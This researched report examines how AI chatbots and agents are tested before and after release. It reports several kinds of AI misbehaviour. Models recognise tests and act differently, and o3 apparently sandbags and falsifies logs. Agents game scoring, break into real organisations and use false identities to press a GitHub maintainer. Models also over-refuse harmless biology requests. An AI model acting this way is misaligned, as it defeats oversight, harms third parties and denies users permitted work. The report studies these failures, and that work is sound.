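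### Simulated customers are too patient

Asking a model to play a user only helps if the model behaves enough like a real user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using an existing benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers, normally played by a model. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

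For each kind of behaviour, such as being polite or complaining about a mistake, they measured similarity with this formula:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. If 20 per cent of human messages contain complaints but only 5 per cent of simulated ones do, the similarity is 100 × 10/25, or 40. The researchers averaged four groups of these scores with two other measures, one comparing how often the agent succeeded and the other comparing how the customers rated it.

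The best simulator scored 76 overall, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The gap was largest for communication style, where the best simulator scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. Simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than real people, and tended to give all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers tried something else instead of objecting. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

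More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, which gives little reason to assume that the stronger models released since are much more realistic. None of the four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored above 67.2.

The study may understate the difference between simulations and real life, because its participants were crowd workers playing a part. Someone who has actually lost a flight is likely to be angrier. The study also didn't test abusive users, so it can't show how well a model imitates them.

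*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing, and found a large gap there too. The simulators missed some common behaviour and produced some that real users didn't show. Combining simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

### Training or testing?

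The evidence does not show that models generally need real hostile messages for training. Anthropic's results show that model-written examples can work well when the developer can describe what it wants to block. Weapons-related content is easier to describe than insults or manipulation, whose meaning often depends on who is speaking and what came before. Real conversations are probably still more useful for insults and manipulation, although much of the direct evidence is several years old. Even in those cases, a developer may need its logs only to learn the tactics and can have a model write the training messages.

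The case for human attackers in testing is much stronger. In Anthropic's project, people repeatedly found faults that the synthetic data and automated tests had missed. These people were paid testers or volunteers who had chosen to attack a system, so their success is a good reason to invite outsiders to do the same, but not to release an unprepared chatbot to everyone.

Real users are harder to replace when a developer wants to know how often people become abusive, what distressed people say, or how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks. Paid attackers and simulated customers can't reliably provide this information. A developer can get it from a limited release or existing conversations, without training on the hostile messages.

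Researchers could settle more of the question about training by training three copies of a classifier on equal numbers of examples. The first copy would get real hostile messages, the second model-written messages based on the same users' tactics, and the third messages written from rules alone. Researchers could then test all three on real conversations from a later month, labelled by people who hadn't worked on the training data. If the third copy did as well as the others, developers would have little reason to collect real abuse for training.

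## What does it cost to shield a system or hold it back?

After withdrawing Tay, Microsoft tried to keep its next English-language chatbot, Zo, out of trouble by having it avoid difficult subjects (BloombergQuint, *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*). Microsoft released Zo on a single messaging app in December 2016, and Fortune (2016) found it unclear what the company hoped to learn from it there.

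### Zo and the word "Muslim"

In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a journalist described chatting with Zo for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a mention of her bar mitzvah, but answered normally when she said she had church on Sunday. Zo reacted to a flagged word regardless of the rest of the message, and ended the conversation if she persisted.

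The blocked subjects were mostly those that trolls had raised with Tay. A filter that only matches words can't distinguish a Muslim teenager from someone attacking Muslims, so blocking these subjects to keep attackers out also restricted the people they attack.

The filter didn't stop every offensive remark either. In 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and in its fourth message the chatbot said the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft said such replies were rare and it had seen no coordinated attack on Zo. It had trained Zo on public conversations and some private chats, so the remark may have come from that data. Blocking sensitive words in users' messages wouldn't help when a question contains none.

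These are individual conversations, so they don't show how often Zo failed. Microsoft kept it running until 2019 and counted more than 100 million conversations, with no public collapse like Tay's. But there were other ways to prevent such a collapse. The chief executive of Pandorabots, a chatbot company, told Quartz that its bots remember details within a conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything they retain for other users. She said groups from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt one of its chatbots and failed. Requiring human approval controls what a chatbot learns without forbidding users to mention their religion.

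### Whose words a filter removes

Filters on pretraining data can make the same mistake. The builders of C4, the web collection that Li and colleagues later used as their clean text, discarded every page containing any word on a "bad" words list. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the pages the list had removed. Only 31 per cent of a sample of these pages fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

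The list also removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. These figures depend on a classifier trained on tweets, which seems to make many mistakes on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled African American. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts the classifier was least confident about, but in only 23 per cent of those it was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The list probably does remove African American English at a higher rate than White-aligned English, but the exact rate is uncertain.

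The list also did some of what its users wanted. The native speakers more often judged texts inappropriate or stereotyped in the version of C4 that was not filtered with it, although they often disagreed with one another.

### What happens to the model

The loss of text matters most if it makes a model worse for the people concerned. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested this on GPT-2 using several methods of reducing toxicity. The paper measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next word. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

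One method steered the model's internal activations away from text that a toxicity classifier flagged. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned a minority identity, which means the typical probability of the correct next word fell to about half its previous value for the first group and less than a quarter for the second. People who compared the models' continuations of tweets also found that quality fell more when the tweet was in African American English.

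Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all the methods relied on. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also mentions minority groups, so a classifier learns to treat any mention of them as a sign of abuse.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 from which they had removed pages that Perspective API scored as toxic. Their strictest filter kept 22 per cent of the pages. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 44 to 17 per cent. But accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent, and the model's average loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model a third of its size.

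Before its training data was filtered, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well. After filtering, it predicted text about the women less well than text about the men. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best. The smaller corpus may explain much of the general decline, but it doesn't obviously explain why predictions worsened more for some groups than for others.

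Strict filtering also made the toxicity scores less trustworthy. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 per cent of the strictest model's continuations that Perspective API rated as probably toxic. Human raters found far fewer of the high-scoring continuations toxic than the scores predicted. At that point, a developer who filters harder to lower the score may be removing mostly harmless text.

The average loss can hide this kind of damage, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters on a model's output. Suppose the model tries again whenever the filter rejects a text, and every text has at least a probability ε of getting through. The filter then can't reduce the probability of any text to less than ε times its old value. For a text of n tokens, this gives

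increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) / n

If the filter rejected 99 of every 100 texts about women, ε would be 0.01. For a text of 500 tokens, the loss would rise by less than 0.01, too little for most developers to notice, even though the model would hardly ever write about women. To find the fault, a developer would have to count how often the model writes about each group.

### Do current filters do better?

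Recent audits still find large differences between groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on sentences from the web. The table shows the percentage of sentences that C4's word list and each guard model flagged.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Mentions of men | Mentions of women |
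|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text. The researchers also didn't match the sentences for content. If web pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic, some of the gap comes from that difference in content rather than from bias in the systems.

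Their manual check, however, suggests that many flags are wrong. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those the guard models flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

The direction of the bias depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports that the C4 word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Perspective API removed about 0.1 per cent of each. A filter that kept only pages resembling a "high-quality" collection removed 33.1 per cent of the mentions of women and 44.6 per cent of the mentions of men. Quality filters can remove far more text that mentions a group than toxicity filters do, even though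 nobody uses them to protect users from abuse. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

None of these newer audits trained a model on the filtered text, so it is unclear whether filtering still makes chatbots serve these groups worse, now that chatbots get much more pretraining data and post-training than GPT-2 did. Outsiders can't easily find out from the developers because, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, recent technical reports contain less detail about filtering than earlier ones. Outsiders could instead test the finished chatbots by sending the same request in two dialects and comparing the answers.

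### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Early tests for it used questions that sound dangerous but aren't. One of them, OR-Bench, found that among 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in biology using 47 sets of three requests for help with protein research. The requests in each set differed only in their target. In one set, a researcher wants to design a protein that binds to a human protein, to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US list of controlled agents. In May 2026, they sent each request five times to each of 19 models.

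The share of requests refused ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. That range isn't a measure of over-refusal, because two-thirds of the requests involved a pathogen or a toxin, and a developer might reasonably want a model to decline some of them. A more useful measure is Youden's J, which here compares refusals at the two ends of the risk scale:

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

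A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the high-risk requests, which suggests it was refusing more harmless requests.

Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues think the software around the models caused these refusals, not the models' judgement. If so, Anthropic could reduce over-refusal without retraining the models, and exposing them to more hostile text wouldn't fix the problem. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had seen models flatly refuse tasks they considered routine. Their results cover one narrow field, and they relied on other models to classify the answers.

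The findings are compatible with the 0.05 per cent refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers on real traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned protein design and a safeguard blocked all of them, the average refusal rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but the biologists couldn't use the product. Refusals do even more harm when a model runs a chain of tasks automatically, because a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

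### Distressed users

A crude safeguard can also treat people in distress as rule-breakers. Someone who writes about suicide, or who believes that the neighbours are sending them messages, needs a careful answer. A chatbot trained only to avoid the subject may give them a stock reply, as Zo did to the user who said she was bullied.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change.

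More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing model answers to difficult messages and rating the chatbot's replies. The company said an update had reduced the replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. In the clinicians' comparisons on difficult conversations, the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The two results came from different conversations and comparisons with different earlier models, so they don't necessarily conflict. Clinicians judging the same reply agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts don't share one standard for a good answer.

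OpenAI set the standards, chose the conversations and reported the results itself. It measured the quality of replies, but not what happened to the people who received them. An outside group could repeat the ratings on a random sample of conversations with personal details removed, but it would have to follow some users, with their consent, to find out whether they were better off.

Much of the improvement drew on clinicians' knowledge, which OpenAI could have sought before releasing ChatGPT. The report is therefore weak evidence that developers need distressed users' messages for training.

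### LaMDA and the cost of waiting

A developer can avoid all these public failures by not releasing the system. Google presented its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but had given the public only limited access to it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Soon afterwards Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that a mistake carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, according to CNBC.

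Google lost much of its lead through the delay. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In February 2023 Google hurriedly announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and an advertisement for it contained a factual error about a space telescope. The market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google also missed more than a year of evidence about how ordinary people use and misuse a chatbot, and the public went without a useful product.

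The benefit to the public is much harder to establish. LaMDA could have misled or insulted people if Google had released it in 2021 or 2022, but nobody can count incidents that didn't happen. ChatGPT's record gives a rough idea of what they would have been, since it had similar faults and reached a huge audience within weeks. By holding LaMDA back, Google could delay the public's exposure to chatbots, but only until a competitor released one.

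### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decision had a firmer basis than Google's because testers had observed a fault in the model itself. The likely harm is also harder to undo than an embarrassing reply, since an agent that exceeds its authority can delete files or enter other people's systems. Customers went without any improvements the new model offered, and OpenAI lost revenue and the chance to see how the model behaved when others used it.

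The avoided harm is again unobserved, but OpenAI can estimate it better than Google could. It could multiply the failure rate in realistic tests by the number of tasks it expected customers to run, have people judge how serious a sample of the test incidents would have been outside the laboratory, and publish the results. Without figures like these, outsiders can't tell whether critics are right to call a delay excessive or the company is right to call it prudent.

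## How realistic should tests be?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. A decision like that is sound only if a model behaves in tests roughly as it would with customers. The results can mislead if the inputs differ from those in real use, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. More realistic tests reduce both problems, but they can hurt people outside the laboratory.

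### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every test, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If it mistakes one real conversation in 20 for a test after release, its actual rate is 4.8 per cent, nearly five times the measured rate.

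This awareness can grow without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how it developed in o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They examined versions of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

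Alignment tests check whether a model deceives or cheats. During one stage of o3's training, the share of runs on these tests in which its written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, a figure Apollo Research and OpenAI first published in September 2025. OpenAI had not trained the model on these tests. In tests of ability, such as hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero.

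The researchers also measured a broader habit they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when the task doesn't mention either. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because it also occurred in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Metagaming did not reliably make o3 behave better, and later training had mixed effects. In a test where the model was under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs at the end of ability training to 2.7 per cent in the released version, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test of whether the model would deliberately score badly to avoid restrictions, metagaming rose over the same period from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

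The improvement in the log test may have come from later training making the model more honest, or from it teaching the model to leave thoughts about being tested out of its written reasoning. The researchers wrote on OpenAI's research blog that they could not yet tell which. Counting written remarks may therefore miss much of a model's evaluation awareness.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from conversations people have already had. These tests are called *production evaluations* because "production" is the industry's word for a product in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method.

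The researchers choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. If a user insulted the released model for six messages and the sixth was chosen, the unreleased model receives all six, along with the released model's earlier replies, and answers the sixth.

An automated auditor then searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, with fixed instructions, counts the known kinds. The result is a forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by repeating the count on real conversations.

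The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and other identifying information before the tests, and the researchers published only overall rates and comparisons.

These precautions reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. Scatter Lab's filters missed some real names in the messages used to build its chatbot Luda, and a ChatGPT user who agrees to share data may have pasted in a friend's messages. The researchers also left out Temporary Chats, which some people may use for the subjects they find hardest to discuss, so the forecasts may be less reliable for distressed users.

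To find out whether replayed conversations look like tests, the researchers had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify exchanges as real use or tests. They also checked the written reasoning of the GPT-5.2 model that took part in the exchanges. The table shows the percentage of exchanges with each sign of evaluation awareness.

| Source of the exchange | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
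|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |

The copies of GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests only slightly more often than real ones. They seemed to identify the other tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked could act on that knowledge, though it won't necessarily do so.

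### Did the forecasts come true?

The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about its use of tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They also applied the method to earlier releases.

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For prohibited content, the researchers also compared replay with an older OpenAI test made of messages that had caused trouble before. Replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older test in 7. A test made only of difficult messages can still find serious faults, but it gives less information about how often they will occur.

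Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but was no better on average. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for 8 out of 11.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. This error, like most of the large ones, seems to have come mainly from differences between the test software and the real product, so tests need realistic software as well as realistic messages.

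Replay would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, according to a later reconstruction. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common. Like any test on a sample, replay will probably miss very rare failures.

Replay also can't show how users would respond to the new model, which matters particularly for hostile input. Someone who gave up when the old model refused might have found a way past the new one. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates in early experiments, but those estimates concerned average behaviour, not determined attackers. Google DeepMind found in its work on Gemini that testing with attacks developed against an older model can make a newer one look safer than it is.

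Outsiders can use the method on a smaller scale. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted 63.9 per cent of the time which of two models would misbehave more. Their estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The estimates from WildChat are too imprecise to justify approving a release, but they could help an outside group check a company's claims.

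### Agents need something to act on

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems would solve this, but as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

The researchers instead had another model simulate the result of each action. This model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of similar actions, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

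A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all of it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judging model's instructions, so a different judge might still notice a difference. Even so, a developer can test an agent fairly realistically without letting it change anything outside the test.

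### When tests reached real organisations

Several tests in 2026 lacked that separation. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

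*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. That resembles metagaming, except that these agents acted on it and another company bore the consequences. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

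On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. One of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

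The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project on GitHub. It used false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no harm, but said that in several cases this had depended on people being careful rather than on any reliable technical barrier.

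Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often a new run would go wrong, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description also made it appear that there was no permitted way to succeed, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed.

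The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual data transfers until 28 July. It then stopped the runs within an hour. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It is arranging an independent review by METR. In future AISI will require a specific reason for internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that each task has a permitted solution.

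CyberScoop noted that the agents in all three organisations' tests were trying to solve a challenge. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful models. That explanation doesn't fit AISI's case well, because AISI doesn't sell the models and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules.

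AISI can't yet say how far the agents thought the situation was fictional. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but an agent that mistakes the real internet for part of an exercise may behave worse because it treats a real maintainer as an invented character. Making the test more realistic doesn't remove that danger unless the tester also limits what the agent can reach.

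### A shop that people tried to cheat

Anthropic's Project Vend let people try to exploit an agent in a setting where mistakes had minor consequences. In *Project Vend*, Willison describes the first phase, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. The agent, named Claudius, had to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office's messaging service.

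Claudius lost money and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees also goaded it into bad sales, according to Anthropic's account, reposted in xskill's *Project Vend*. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius software to keep track of customers and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Its business results improved, but Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a "capable" agent and a "completely robust" one.

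A trial in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal showed that gap. Citing an invented company rule, a journalist told Claudius that it had to stop charging for goods, and it cut all its prices to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). Claudius also gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. It lost more than $1,000, according to Ben's Bites' *In an experiment, Claude ran a vending machine in the WSJ newsroom*. Joe Wilkins of the technology site Futurism reports that the organisers ended the trial after three weeks.

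A paid tester could have invented the same rule. The newsroom added people with their own reasons to keep trying, including free goods and a good story. They also knew they were dealing with an AI agent, and its mistakes mostly cost money. But journalists playing with a snack machine are not much like abusive or distressed users, so the trial was a better test of resistance to trickery than of responses to other kinds of negative input.

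### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Separate rules apply to real-world tests of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing or border control. The relevant text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to run a real-world test outside an official programme must get the national authority to approve its plan. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The company must also register the test. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

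The European Commission's *Recital 141*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, calls for informed consent because testing could affect individuals. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data, and authorities can make unannounced inspections.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened these rules in July 2026. Article 60 now also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states permit tests of AI in another group of products, including aircraft and machinery, if they first set up a framework with similar protections.

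The wider testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Companies can therefore test systems on the public well before those systems have to meet the full requirements.

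These rules would barely affect most of the cases in this debate. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so its developer doesn't need approval under Article 60 to test it on the public. Consent also works only when the tester knows who will take part. The maintainer on GitHub never joined AISI's test, so nobody could have asked for their consent.

Testing whether a system will generate images of child sexual abuse raises a different problem, because a system that fails the test can produce illegal material. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will ban systems intended to make such images, and systems that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's explanatory text says the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance. But the exception depends on a defence under national law, so a tester can't assume it applies everywhere in the EU.

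In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images without committing an offence. US federal law then had no general exemption for such testing. A developer without legal protection can still examine its training data and test safeguards that block a request before the model produces an image, but it risks prosecution if it tests what the model produces when those safeguards fail.

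### From replayed logs to open release

A developer can make its tests more realistic in stages. The table lists them roughly in order, with what each adds.

| Stage | Added realism | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | Real users' messages, about as often as they occur | Private information may reach staff or leak |
| Simulated tools and users | The system can act over many steps and get responses | Little for outsiders, but an easy simulation can create false confidence |
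| Paid attackers in a closed system | People adapt to the system's replies | Testers meet disturbing material |
| Trial inside the company | Real work, files and money | Mistakes can damage the company's own systems or expose staff data |
| Supervised trial with outsiders | Participants have their own aims and owe the developer nothing | Participants can lose money or receive harmful replies |
| Limited release | Ordinary people use the system unsupervised for weeks | Vulnerable users and bystanders may be harmed before anyone notices |
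| Open release | Organised attackers arrive, and rare failures appear | Failures can reach millions of people, and some can't be undone |

The order works only if the system's powers stay the same, and they often don't. AISI's test had no users and belonged near the top of the table, yet internet access allowed its agents to deceive strangers. The newsroom trial was several stages further down, but its agent controlled little more than a shop. Developers therefore have to limit what a system can do separately from how many people can use it. A chatbot that can only write replies may be ready for a limited release while the same model, connected to email and the open internet, should still be working with simulated tools.

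## Who is harmed by exposure?

Developing a chatbot exposes people to abuse even if no outsider can use it, because someone usually has to read and label hostile text before a filter can recognise it. Other people encounter abuse later, when they test the chatbot or when a public chatbot targets them. Some researchers also ask whether exposure to abuse could harm the model.

### Workers who label abuse

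In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a classifier that checks ChatGPT's output, and to help remove toxic text from training data. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine, that some passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

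About three dozen people did the labeling. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Some passages had more than 1,000 words. Sama said the number was 70 per shift, or nearly eight minutes each. Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered supervisors, benefits and other costs.

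All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to work faster. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

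Perrigo also read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, so the account of the pay and contracts is well supported. The account of the psychological effects rests on four anonymous interviews. The interviews are credible evidence that the work hurt some people, but we can't tell from them how many of the three dozen workers it hurt or for how long.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker said they had told managers that the work was how they provided for their families. Ending the exposure without replacing the income harmed the same people financially.

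Perrigo's earlier investigation of Sama's work for Facebook led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. In January 2025, data workers sued the American labelling company Scale AI, alleging psychological trauma from disturbing material. The lawsuits rest on workers' own accounts, and clinical studies are better evidence of how common such injuries are.

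### What clinical interviews found

The closest clinical evidence concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts, images and videos can stay online. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who worked for international contractors. They also compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical-support workers who didn't expect to handle large amounts of graphic material. Clinicians interviewed everyone in the American groups.

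| Measure | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
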